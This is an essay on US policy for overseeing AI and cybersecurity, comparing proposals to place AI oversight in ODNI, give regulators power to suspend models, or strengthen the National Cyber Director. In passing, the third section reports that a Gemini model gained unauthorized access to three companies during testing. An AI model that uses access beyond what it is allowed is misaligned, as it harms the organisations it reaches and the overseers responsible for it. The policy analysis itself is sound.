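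The proposal is less convincing as a remedy for the failures in cybersecurity. ODNI was already responsible for combining intelligence on hackers, but senators still received conflicting accounts of whether Salt Typhoon was inside the phone networks. In 2025, ODNI also decided to dissolve the center that did this work. Assigning the office a second subject would not by itself provide the staff it needs.

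The proposal could also discourage reporting, since a developer willing to tell CAISI that its model behaved badly in a test may be more cautious if the report goes to the intelligence agencies. Officials might then classify the combined warning, so that hospitals could not read it. Rosen and Covino anticipated the classification problem and called for channels at suitable levels of secrecy, but people who know what each industry can use would have to work on those channels constantly.

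### Authority before titles

Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, think the choice of office matters less than what the office can do. They argue that a new title "will accomplish little without clear objectives, authorities and accountability." Both work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, and Cilluffo served on the Solarium Commission. They wrote after Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorized access to three companies during testing.

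They would have evaluators work inside the leading AI companies, with access comparable to an employee's and freedom to publish safety findings. Developers would have to report serious incidents quickly and preserve the evidence. When a model's abilities clearly exceeded its safeguards, "designated authorities" could limit or suspend work on it until independent reviewers had seen enough evidence to let it continue.

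This is the only proposal here that would directly fix the government's lack of power over companies. A similar reporting duty would have brought CISA into the Colonial Pipeline case without help from the FBI. With the power to require repairs, the government could have forced phone companies to act on known weaknesses before Salt Typhoon. The proposal would not have settled the Kaseya dispute, in which the FBI already had the information and the agencies disagreed about what to do with it.

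Cilluffo and Sellers are right that a powerless office achieves little, but they understate how much it matters who gets the power. They do not say who the "designated authorities" would be. A developer would want to know whether it had to satisfy NSA, Commerce or both, and the two could make quite different mistakes. An authority that can stop a company's main product will also attract lobbying from the company's competitors.

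### Intelligence, AI and cyber policy under one official

Since November 2026, Jay Clayton has been Director of National Intelligence, head of the AI task force and acting National Cyber Director, which gives the United States a small test of concentrating responsibility in one person. In October, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported mostly positive views in Washington of his work on the task force, which was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The task force had held its first official meeting only four days earlier, so these views were more about Clayton than about the arrangement.

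The clearest benefit so far is a consistent public explanation. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Clayton spoke on three television networks on the morning of November 22, after cabinet secretaries gave varying accounts of the technology outages. He said the outages were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state, and warned Americans to expect more interruptions as organizations modernized their systems. If he had held these posts during Salt Typhoon, he might also have had to explain why the intelligence assessments conflicted.

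He would not have had the power to make phone companies fix their networks, and Commerce could still restrict another model without his consent.

The arrangement also weakens the separation between intelligence and domestic policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. On ABC, Clayton declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. He may have had a good reason, and another official might have declined too. But when the same official protects intelligence sources and explains cyberattacks, the public has no separate cyber director to press for a fuller answer.

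Concentrating responsibility also removes the backup that dividing it provides. If Clayton resigned, intelligence, AI coordination and cyber policy would all need a new leader at once.

### Would a law protect an office the president ignores?

Even when a law keeps an office in existence, the president can choose not to use it. The National Cyber Director's office has been established by law since 2021, but in 2026 Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to someone else. The White House science office has been established by law since 1976, but Trump left its director's post unfilled for almost two years during his first term.

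Even the trade representative's stronger wording, "primary responsibility," has not kept other officials out of trade policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with China alongside the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Bessent also took a leading part in AI security in 2026. He had the president's confidence in both cases, and there is little reason to think that giving another official "primary responsibility" for AI would have kept him out.

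A statute still has some value to an office that is out of favor. The staff can keep working, Congress can question the director, and the next president inherits an office to build on. John Bolton abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator by having an aide announce it, which he could not have done to the present office.

The trade representative is better protected because some trade measures legally depend on the office. Under a 1974 law, for example, the representative investigates unfair foreign practices and can impose tariffs in response, subject to the president's direction. A president who wants to use that law needs the office to function.

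Congress could make the cyber director useful in the same way. It could require Commerce to consult the director before restricting access to an AI model on security grounds, as Commerce would then have had to do in June. It could also require the director's approval before Homeland Security uses the federal fund for major cyber incidents. An acting director would need the same power, or a vacancy could delay help during an attack. These changes would give agencies a reason to call the office, but a president who disliked the director's answer could still overrule it or appoint a director more likely to agree.
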